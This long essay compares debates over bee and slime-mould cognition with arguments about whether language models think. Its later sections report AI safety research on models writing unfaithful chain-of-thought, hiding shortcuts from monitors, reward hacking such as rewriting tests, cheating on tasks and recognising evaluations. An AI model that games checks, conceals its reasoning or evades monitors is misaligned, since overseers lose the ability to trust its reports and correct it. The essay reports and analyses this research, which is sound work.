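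Slime mould experts told NPR in 2000 that the maze result was nothing remarkable, while Nakagaki's institute announced the same result as a world first. But specialists aren't always harder to surprise than other people. Perry (2017) wrote that insect researchers "often have healthy reservations" about crediting their animals with sophisticated cognition, and Chittka had studied bees for decades when the finding on bees and the number zero surprised him.

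An experiment can surprise a reader and still leave her unsure what it has shown. In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that bees have a concept of sameness. She expects a bee with the concept to pass the matching test 90% of the time, and a bee without it 10% of the time. The overall chance of a pass is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so a pass surprises her. It raises her estimate that bees have the concept to 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 50%.

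Then she reads about Cope's network and decides that a bee without the concept would pass 90% of the time too. A pass is now no evidence either way, so her estimate that bees have the concept goes back to 10%. She had underestimated what a simple mechanism can do. But her estimate doesn't fall below 10%, because the network is no evidence that bees lack the concept. People are therefore wrong to read a deflationary explanation as proof that the animal is stupid.

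### The honeybee dance

Biologists had a longer and angrier version of this argument over the honeybee's dance. Karl von Frisch at first thought bees relied mainly on smell to find food that a nestmate had discovered. In the 1940s he concluded that a returning forager's waggle dance shows the food's direction and distance. On the vertical comb, straight up stands for the direction of the sun. If the dancer runs 40 degrees to the right of straight up, the food lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun. A longer run means the food is farther away.

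Karl von Frisch wrote to a friend about his work on honeybee language, "If you think I'm crazy, you'd be wrong," but added that he could understand why the friend might think so. Times Higher Education's *The Dancing Bees and the Discovery of the Honeybee Language*, a review of a book by the historian Tania Munz, says that biologists then generally accepted his work for 20 years.

In 1967 the Californian biologist Adrian Wenner, soon joined by Patrick Wells, attacked the claim that bees read each other's dances. They did not deny that the dances have a pattern that a human observer can read, but they held that recruits, the bees that follow a dance and then fly out, find food by smell alone. According to SHiPS Resource Center (1994), they pointed out that von Frisch himself had once favoured this idea. Washington Examiner's *The Bee's Needs*, another review of Munz's book, places Wenner among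 American scientists who were unimpressed by bees in general and had been trained in behaviourism, the school that tried to explain behaviour without appeal to minds.

Their evidence included a 1969 report by Wenner, Wells and Dennis Johnson that when foragers were collecting unscented sugar water, recruits tended to search for a site with the scent that the foragers had brought home on earlier days. A direct flight should take recruits about a minute, but many need five or ten, according to Live Science's *Dancing Bees Speak in Code*, and some never arrive. This is hard to explain if foragers have given them directions.

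To settle the matter, researchers needed a dance that pointed somewhere other than where the dancer had been. James Gould produced one in the 1970s. If a bright lamp shines on the comb, bees treat it as the sun and use it as their reference direction instead of straight up. Gould painted over the three small simple eyes on top of the dancers' heads, which made them less sensitive to light, so they ignored the lamp and danced by gravity. The recruits, whose eyes were unpainted, read the dance by the lamp.

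If the dancer runs 40 degrees to the right of straight up and the lamp is 90 degrees to the right, a recruit that takes the lamp for the sun sees a run 50 degrees to the left of it. The recruit should then fly 50 degrees to the left of the real sun, toward a place the dancer has never been. Gould's recruits mostly turned up at the places predicted from the lamp's position. Smell can't easily explain this, because the dancers carried no scent from those places.

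In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) tracked recruits by radar. They fitted tiny transponders to 19 bees that had attended dances, and these bees flew straight to the area around the food. Other recruits, which the team released away from the hive, flew in the direction that would have been right from the hive. Much of the extra time recruits take to arrive went on searching at the end, because the dance doesn't lead a bee to an exact spot.

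Wenner was wrong about the dance but right that smell matters. *The language of honeybees* describes a three-phase model by Tautz and Sandeman in which the dance guides recruits to a broad area, they search it, and scent leads them to the flowers. The first phase is called the "von Frisch phase" and the last the "Wenner phase". Von Frisch received his share of the Nobel Prize in 1973, before Gould published his main result, which is some of the best evidence for the discovery. I think Wenner's challenge helped the field because it made people design experiments that could have shown von Frisch was wrong.

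Von Frisch had come to think more highly of what bees could do, but not of how they think. He always put "language" in quotation marks, and he believed that insects act mostly on instinct. When the young biologist Randolf Menzel asked him in 1967 where in the brain a bee might keep its memory of flowers, he replied, "Why in the brain? Isn't it much too small?"

### What was at stake in the bee's map

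*The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023), a history of a continuing dispute, quotes Menzel telling that story. A cognitive map is an animal's overall representation of where things are, which it can use to work out a new route. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats have one. He was already known for explaining rats' behaviour in mental terms, and a rival had complained in 1935 that his rats were "buried in thought".

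The main disagreement over insects is between Menzel and Rüdiger Wehner, who were doctoral students together under Martin Lindauer, himself a student of von Frisch. In 1990 they agreed that bees and ants have no cognitive map. They had been unable to replicate a 1986 experiment in which Gould claimed to show that honeybees take new short cuts.

Menzel later changed his mind. In an experiment published in 2000, his team moved a feeder in a circle around the hive so that the bees visiting it could not learn a fixed route home. When the team caught these bees and released them somewhere unfamiliar, the bees flew home much faster than expected on their first attempt. In 2005 the team used radar to follow displaced bees. Each bee flew in the direction it had learned, found nothing, searched for a while, and then flew directly to the hive or the feeder.

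Wehner, who works mainly on desert ants, thinks insects have a set of separate tools. One tracks the distance and direction travelled, while another recognises landmarks. Each produces a direction, and the insect follows a weighted combination of them. If one tool gives north with a weight of 2 and another gives east with a weight of 1, the insect goes about 27 degrees east of north. It does this without knowing where it is. Holk Cruse and Wehner built a computer model on this principle and found that it reproduced Menzel's results without a map.

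The two camps agree on what a cognitive map would be, whereas Kacelnik's dispute with Lyon and Levin is over words. Dhein argues that the camps still disagree because they have different aims and methods and study different animals. Open desert gives an ant few landmarks, so Menzel isn't surprised that experiments there find only simple strategies. He also objects that the model takes its settings from walking ants. Menzel and Giurfa had already complained that researchers choose the toolbox because it sounds simpler and insects have small brains. They wrote that nobody knows whether a map might be the more economical arrangement for a brain.

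Several honeybee researchers told Dhein that they had lost sight of what the argument was about. Dhein responds that the two sides are also competing for a limited number of students, academic posts and grants, and that the winner will shape the future of von Frisch's tradition. This competition helps to explain why the argument has lasted, but it doesn't show which side is right. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Dhein is "a big fan of both sides" and expects better knowledge of insect brains to help settle the argument.

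Menzel keeps looking for richer knowledge in bees. In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structure*, Wang, Chen and Menzel (2025) again used radar to test whether recruits expect the landmarks that guided the dancer, in an area the recruits have never visited. They concluded that recruits do. If they are right, a recruit learns more from the dance than a direction and a distance.

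### Two opposite mistakes

Wehner worries about anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting animals with human thoughts and feelings, while Menzel worries about the opposite error, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial": refusing in advance to see human-like traits that animals may have. Levin describes a wider version of Menzel's concern in the IAI TV interview, where he says that "mind blindness", a failure to notice minds in unfamiliar bodies, holds science back.

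De Waal also argued that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes lie behind the behaviour. This is persuasive for chimpanzees and people, whose common ancestor lived only several million years ago. But the last common ancestor of people and bees lived more than 500 million years ago, and the slime mould is a far more distant relative. Menzel suspects that bees and vertebrates inherited some basic learning machinery from that ancestor, but that is much less than inheriting insight. De Waal's argument therefore gives bee researchers little more than a reason to keep an open mind.

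His argument about unfair tests was stronger. Children in comparison studies often sit on a parent's lap and take instructions from a member of their own species, while apes face a stranger of another species, sometimes through bars. If the children do better, the conditions may be part of the reason.

In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner described another source of unfairness, "anthropofabulation", in which people measure animals against an inflated picture of human thinking that humans don't meet either. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, which applies the idea to machines, observes that comparative psychologists have worked hard to avoid false positives caused by anthropomorphism, but have only recently begun to address false negatives caused by treating humans as the standard.

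An experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, published in 1931, shows why we may have an inflated picture of human thinking. Maier hung two strings from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to fasten a weight to one string and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a string as if by accident and set it moving. Many then found the solution within a minute. When he asked how they had thought of it, most did not mention the moving string, though it had probably given them the idea.

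When a critic says that a bumblebee only put two associations together, it is fair to ask how often people do the same and call it reasoning. But even if people often do, that doesn't show that the bee reasoned. If a swinging string cued Maier's subjects, their success involved less reasoning than it felt like. People can still explain afterwards why a pendulum works and use one elsewhere, and the bees haven't shown anything comparable.

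### In defence of killjoys

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth thinks that deflationary explanations are judged too harshly. Her 2010 paper "Clever animals and killjoy explanations in comparative psychology", whose abstract appears in Improbable Research's *Consternation about cleverness of humans & others* (2013), starts from the fact that biology is full of complexity that arises from simple processes. Biologists find examples such as evolution and the organisation of insect societies awe-inspiring. Yet when someone shows that a clever-looking animal is using a simple mechanism, colleagues tend to be disappointed and treat the finding almost as a denial that animals and people have anything in common.

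Shettleworth replies that people also use simple, unconscious mechanisms, as psychologists keep discovering. On this view, the four-neuron circuit for ranking zero doesn't necessarily set bees apart from humans.

This brings her closer to de Waal than the labels suggest. In 2010 he and Pier Francesco Ferrari also urged researchers to study the basic processes that many species share, rather than ask which species have the most impressive abilities. Wystrach and Graham (2012), in *What can we learn from studies of insect navigation*, cite both papers for this approach and apply it to insects. They start with simple orientation reflexes and ask how much of insects' route-learning and apparent map-reading these can explain.

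Shettleworth doesn't object to the word "cognition" either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts her broad definition, which covers the mechanisms by which animals take in, process, store and act on information. A honeybee's matching circuit would count as cognition under this definition, whether or not it gives the bee a concept. Slime moulds are excluded because they aren't animals, though their tubes might otherwise count too.

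Her defence relies on a weak assumption, that one can tell a simple mechanism from a higher one. In *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, Buckner describes the field's usual rule that researchers may offer a cognitive explanation only after ruling out associative ones. He thinks some newer models undermine this rule because they meet the usual criteria for both. Cope's network, for example, learns by association but still passes transfer tests, which were supposed to show something more than association. A killjoy explanation like this is useful for its predictions, whether it is called associative or cognitive.

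### What sells a paper, and how good the data are

One researcher told Subramanian, in a passage quoted by Science and Culture Today, that applying the word "emotion" to a jellyfish would "sell my paper better", and added that scientists are human beings. This is one person's remark, but researchers probably feel the same pressure to use "concept", "zero" and "insight", since a paper reporting only that bees prefer cards with less on them would have got less attention than one about zero.

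Debunking a famous claim also attracts attention, and "bees cheat at maths" or "a slime mould is just physics" makes a good headline. Readers who give less weight to exciting claims because of the incentives behind them should treat exciting debunkings the same way.

Small samples are a more serious problem. Three of eight very experienced bumblebees pulled the coiled string, which at the usual 95% confidence level is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Five of 15 observers learned the two-step puzzle box, which is consistent with anything from 12% to 62%. These samples are enough to show that some bees can do the tasks, but far too small to compare species or training methods. The zero experiment had ten bees in each group. Each bee made many choices, but its own habits affected all of them, so a hundred choices by ten bees are weaker evidence than one choice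 each by a hundred bees.

Repeating experiments would help, and bees are cheaper and more plentiful than apes. When researchers have revisited insect experiments, the conclusions have often changed, as they did with the *Sphex* wasps, the above/below task and Gould's short cuts.

Benjamin Farrar, Ljerka Ostojić and Nicola Clayton surveyed 210 animal cognition researchers for a 2021 paper in PLOS ONE. Nearly all agreed that replications matter and that the field does too few. About 73% thought that parts of the field could face a "replication crisis" if researchers carried out replications. Respondents were also more worried about bias in the field than in their own work, though they can't all be less biased than average. Over 70% called Morgan's canon useful, though many added reservations.

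In another survey, published in 2024, Matthew Zipple, Marcela Benítez and two colleagues asked 100 animal behaviour researchers which groups of animals, including insects, have emotions and consciousness. Almost all said that most or all primates have emotions, and about two-thirds said that at least some insects do. About 89% saw a problem in denying animals human-like traits, but only 49% saw one in projecting human traits onto them.

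That is a striking reversal for researchers taught to follow Morgan's canon, if these 100 are typical of their field. But the questions were about feeling and awareness, and someone could easily believe that a bee feels something like fear and still doubt that it understands zero.

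## What the results suggest about artificial systems

Language models now draw the same mix of reactions as the bees. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, and its makers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When one does something difficult, some people conclude that it thinks. Others point out that a slime mould can solve a maze. Behind that reply is an argument in three steps:

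1. Slime moulds and bees succeed, without deliberation, at tasks that people thought needed it.
2. Success at such a task therefore doesn't show that whatever succeeded was thinking.
3. A machine's success therefore doesn't show that the machine thinks.

The evidence that organisms can solve complex tasks without thinking is strong for the mould in the maze but weaker for bees, which may not use the simple circuits that researchers have proposed. The computer models of sameness and zero still show that machines can succeed without thinking, whether or not bees work the same way. The models passed tests that had looked like evidence of a concept, and nobody supposes that a simulation of four neurons deliberates.

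People often generalize too broadly from these results. The slime mould experiment shows that solving a maze doesn't require deliberation, but it isn't evidence about whether drafting a contract does. Researchers had to find the simple mechanism for each task separately, and some tasks may not have one.

In principle, though, even consistently intelligent behaviour doesn't prove thought. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds typed conversations by looking up every reply in a list. Its programmers have written a sensible reply for every possible conversation, so all the intelligence is theirs. But the list would be impossibly long. If a conversation has 100 words and each could be any of 1,000, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that copes with conversations nobody foresaw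 must use a more general method. A shortcut is a good explanation for success at one narrow task, but it is much less likely to explain success at thousands of different tasks.

Machines' behaviour is also harder to interpret than that of the organisms. Lawrence (2026) points out in *What Counts As A Mind?* that chatbots learn from human writing and can therefore simulate human thinking, which makes their output look like the work of a mind. A bee's hesitation between two cards would be more informative than a model's "let me think about this", because the model was trained on many examples of people writing that phrase, while the bee has never read about hesitation.

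At most, the slime mould results show that an artificial system's success at a complex task doesn't prove it is intelligent. The system may still be intelligent, just as people can solve mazes by deliberating even though slime moulds solve them without it.

### Competent, intelligent or just well read

In the Jamaica Gleaner's *Is AI really ‘intelligent’?* (2026), Jane Goodall, an emeritus professor in Sydney (not the primatologist), writes that many experts think language models only appear intelligent. She describes their view with Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". But Dennett thought that enough partial competences add up to comprehension, so his theory doesn't support using the phrase to rule out comprehension in a system that can do a great many things.

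Goodall's article is mainly about Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who trained in physics and takes the opposite view. "Few mainstream authors claim that AI is 'real' intelligence," he writes in *What Is Intelligence?*. "I do." He holds that intelligence is basically prediction, and that function is the sign of it. A rock cut in half becomes two rocks, but half a kidney is no longer a kidney, so the kidney has a function and the rock doesn't.

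Goodall wonders whether a definition this wide would make a kidney intelligent too. *Physarum* is a difficult case for the cutting test, because cutting a slime mould in half produces two smaller slime moulds. Language models easily meet the wide definition, but anyone who accepts it still has to find out what a particular model understands.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that models such as ChatGPT understand, believe and intend things. They start from ordinary descriptions of what a model does, such as "it answered a question", and reason that anything that answers questions knows things, and that anything that knows things has beliefs.

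The experiments with organisms show how such a chain of inferences can fail. "The mould solved the maze" is also an ordinary description, but it does not follow that the mould understood the problem. Cappelen and Dever could reply that one description proves little, whereas people can describe a model in thousands of ways that fit together. That reply is reasonable, but it makes their case depend on how well the descriptions hold up when someone tests them.

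David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, thinks comparing language models to slime moulds is misleading. In Eliane Glaser's 2025 Engelsberg Ideas essay *Slime mould versus the people*, he calls the models "the opposite of the slime mould story". The mould seems to have nothing to work with and still does something amazing, while the models have taken in "more libraries than we could imagine", which in his view makes them knowledgeable but not intelligent. He compares the mould's appeal to that of the children at his school who never did their homework but still solved problems easily.

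Glaser dislikes the comparison for a political reason. A former Google manager wrote in an internal document that "Google is basically a slime mold", meaning that it works from the bottom up. Glaser thinks such talk makes very powerful companies sound humble and hides how much their engineers design from the top.

Krakauer is judging a system by what it achieves relative to what it started with. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a formal measure of this kind in 2019, based on how efficiently a system picks up new skills. A honeybee that learns to match colours in 60 trials does well by such a standard, while a model that needed trillions of words does badly. But it is hard to count fairly what each system started with. Natural selection shaped the slime mould's tubes over a very long time, and nobody knows how to compare that with the text a model is trained on.

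His contrast also gives sceptics a different argument about models. They thought less of the mould's success once its mechanism turned out to be simple, but few people expect to find a simple mechanism in a model with a trillion connections. The obvious sceptical explanation for a model's success is that its training data contained the answer, or something close to it. The best test of this is to give the model a problem that nobody has solved.

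### Proofs that were in no library

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Models have proved other major theorems this year, and computers have checked many of those proofs too.

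Krakauer gave his opinion before these results. Mathematicians had access to the same libraries for more than 160 years without finding a proof, so knowledge alone can't explain this proof. He could still say that the model combined great knowledge with a lot of trial and error.

The proof assistant Lean makes trial and error much more useful because it accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules. Checking a proof this way requires no understanding, and the clerks Turing described could have done it. A system could therefore propose steps, keep those that pass and reach a proof without understanding it as a whole, much as bumblebees learned to pull a string because each tug brought the flower closer.

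Proposing proof steps at random wouldn't get far. With only ten plausible choices at each step, a proof of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ candidates, and real proofs are longer. Something in the system must be extremely good at picking promising steps. That is certainly competence, and mathematicians call it insight when they see it in a colleague.

A system that understood the proof should be able to identify which assumptions are essential, for example, or adapt the method to a related problem. Shortening the proof by 99.6% is modest evidence of understanding, because it is hard to know what to leave out of an argument one doesn't follow. However, removing redundant lines is partly mechanical, and the model can use Lean to check whether each shortened version still holds.

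Models do less well when nothing can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge ideas for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each one, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt most confident. The team estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred choice in these pairs 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in 25.

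*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used later research as the standard instead. The team gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did far worse on concrete approaches.

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote of a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Training probably explains much of this gap. On a checkable task, developers can run millions of attempts and reward the model for each correct one, much as researchers reward a bee with sugar water. They have no way to reward good taste in research on that scale.

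Among people, abilities tend to go together, so someone who proved a famous theorem would probably also be a good judge of research proposals in their field. We rely on this without noticing when we call a person intelligent after seeing them do one hard thing. If models' abilities don't go together in the same way, a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be much weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's proof would be.

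### When failure misleads

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in a 2020 paper on comparing people with machines that low scores should be interpreted as carefully as high ones. He uses "competence" in the linguists' sense, for what a system can do, and "performance" for what it does on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a machine may have an ability but fail to show it because of something superficial about the test.

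One of Firestone's examples concerns pictures that fool image-recognition networks, such as a patch of coloured static that a network may confidently label as an animal. He and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such pictures and asked which label a machine would choose. People usually guessed correctly, which suggests that these mistakes don't prove the network sees nothing as people do. People can say that something looks like a bagel without believing that it is one. The network had to pick a label from a fixed list, so it couldn't express that distinction even if it had the information.

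Firestone wants "species-fair" comparisons that put the same limits on humans and machines. Researchers can blur a network's pictures to match human eyesight, or make people choose from the network's list of labels. By the same reasoning, models taking the TASTE test should be allowed to discuss and revise their judgments, as the researchers were.

In the 2021 paper "Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?", Cameron Buckner, who coined "anthropofabulation", looked for comparative bias in four common complaints about neural networks. Critics say the networks need too much data, small changes to a picture can fool them, nobody can see how they work, and they find tricks for scoring well instead of solving the problem. Buckner replies that critics are comparing the networks with an idealised view of people. A child who seems to learn what a dog is from very few examples gets hundreds of different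 views of a single dog by watching it for a minute. People cannot see how their own minds work either, as Maier's two-string experiment suggests.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two mistakes that come from taking humans as the standard. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, language models once seemed worse than people at handling sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received some training on the task first. When he gave models a few examples too, they did at least as well as the people.

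The other mistake is to dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from a person. The bee models can lead people to make the same mistake about animals, because the circuit estimates number without counting and so doesn't seem to have a real sense of number. Millière and Rathkopf would say that an unfamiliar method may still be a good one.

Some unfamiliar methods are worse. A bee that judges number by the length of the shapes' outlines gives the wrong answer when a longer outline doesn't mean more shapes. An experimenter can test for this without deciding how human the bee is. The same test works for machines, and it is fairer than asking whether their methods resemble ours.

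TASTE is hard to interpret for a related reason. Its labels record what experienced people preferred, not which research turned out well. A model that disagrees with a label may judge research poorly, or it may have detected something the researchers missed. Human agreement was only 77%, so some labels are probably wrong. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the models in *IdeaTaste* also fell short when the standard was what researchers published.

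### Reasoning written out before the answer

The comparison with organisms is weakest when it comes to written reasoning. Most current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, whereas a slime mould leaves no account of why it went left. This text often looks exactly like deliberation. For example, Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, quotes reasoning in which the model rejects an attack on a compiler because the model would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

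Whether a language model's written reasoning is deliberation depends on whether the text affects what the model does. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and very rarely on others.

More recent evidence also suggests that a model's written reasoning matters most for difficult problems. Mowshowitz writes that Argon can often avoid giving itself away to a monitor in its reasoning, but that it then does worse on hard tasks. If the written reasoning played no part in solving problems, leaving things out of it should not hurt performance.

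A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which models answered questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

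Maier's subjects had likewise left out the moving string. The omission showed that their account of their thinking was incomplete, not that they hadn't been thinking. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava made a related point about models in July 2026, showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

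Google found that training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
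| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts then rose by the same 26%, it would have taken 126 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

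A convincing explanation can make a checker's work harder. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI safety institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, looked for violations in records of what another OpenAI model had done. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw that model's full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records the comparison used. In other experiments, though, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

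Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of deliberation than anything available from a bee or a slime mould, but it isn't an exact record of how a model reached its answer, and the model may also work out more than it writes down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a short or empty chain of thought doesn't show that the model had nothing to work out.

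### Transfer tests and control groups for machines

A transfer test is harder to design for a language model than for a bee, because the model's training text may include the test, a close copy or a discussion of it. Researchers can write new problems after training ends, or use unsolved ones like the Riemann hypothesis. They can also change the details of a familiar problem so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

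The dispute over whether bees use number also has a direct counterpart in artificial systems. The total length of the shapes' outlines increased with the number of shapes, so a bee could pass the test without using number. Similarly, a model that is rewarded in training for passing an automatic check may learn to pass it without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. For example, a programming model may rewrite the tests that its code is supposed to pass.

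The company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat in 25 situations where they could. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* are 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models differ so much that a general statement about whether "AI" really does the task is of little use, as is one about whether "insects" can count.

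AI models can recognise a test, a difficulty that doesn't arise with bees. Exame reports that in one OpenAI test, six models wrote in 57% to 83.7% of attempts that they might be under evaluation. In records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the figure was 4.6% to 23.5%.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI thinks a model's beliefs about what is being tested may partly explain the difference. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

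Animal psychologists had a similar problem with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, who unknowingly relaxed when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst removed only that cue, by using questioners who didn't know the answer, and Hans failed. The equivalent for a language model is a test it can't distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI says such tests become harder to build as models get better at detecting inconsistencies.

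Control groups are much easier to create with machines than with animals. Raihani had doubts about the bumblebees because nobody had tested bees that were used to the ball but had never got sugar by moving it. As Google's comparison run shows, a developer can train a second copy of a model that differs from the first in only one respect, which is impossible with a bee. The main obstacle is that leading models are extremely expensive to train, so most controlled comparisons use small ones.

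### Looking inside

Knowing the mechanism settled more about slime moulds than more maze experiments could have. With language models, researchers can read every number in the network at every moment, which no biologist can do with a bee, but they struggle to work out what the numbers mean. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares this to the early days of steam engines, when people knew the engines worked but did not understand why.

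The effort to find out is called interpretability research. One of its simplest tools is the linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains with an imaginary model of three neurons. When the model processes text about cats, their average activity is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To check a new piece of text, the probe multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching average and adds up the results. Activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.105, or about 0.67, so the text is probably about cats. Activity of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 0.04, which suggests that the text is about something else.

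Researchers hoped for a while to go much further and list every concept in a network, but by 2025 different teams were producing different lists for the same model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was working on particular problems instead. In December 2026 Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can help with safety within 18 months.

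Some researchers remain ambitious. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron signals he examined in one model had a single main function. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* collects the reactions. Some people at OpenAI called the work a major moment in scientific history, while many interpretability specialists thought it was fine.

Studies of mechanism also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the neuroscientists had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance findings. Méloux and colleagues say that several popular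 interpretability methods can similarly give plausible explanations of networks whose connections are random. If a method appeared to find a concept of honesty in such a network, the finding would be false.

Some newer tools have passed stricter checks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours more informative descriptions. The team used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. They then confirmed these cases by other methods, which was necessary because a fluent description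 can still be wrong.

Tools that probe a model's internals can supply evidence that bee researchers would like to have. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Two models may give the same correct answer, and a probe could show that only one of them was gaming the check. MaBouDi had to infer something similar about the bees from which card they landed on.

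A signal that accompanies a behaviour may not cause it, just as the steady wave in the escaping slime mould may not have caused its choice of direction. In an artificial neural network, researchers can suppress the signal and see whether the behaviour changes, and they can repeat the test a thousand times on identical copies. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses some monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.
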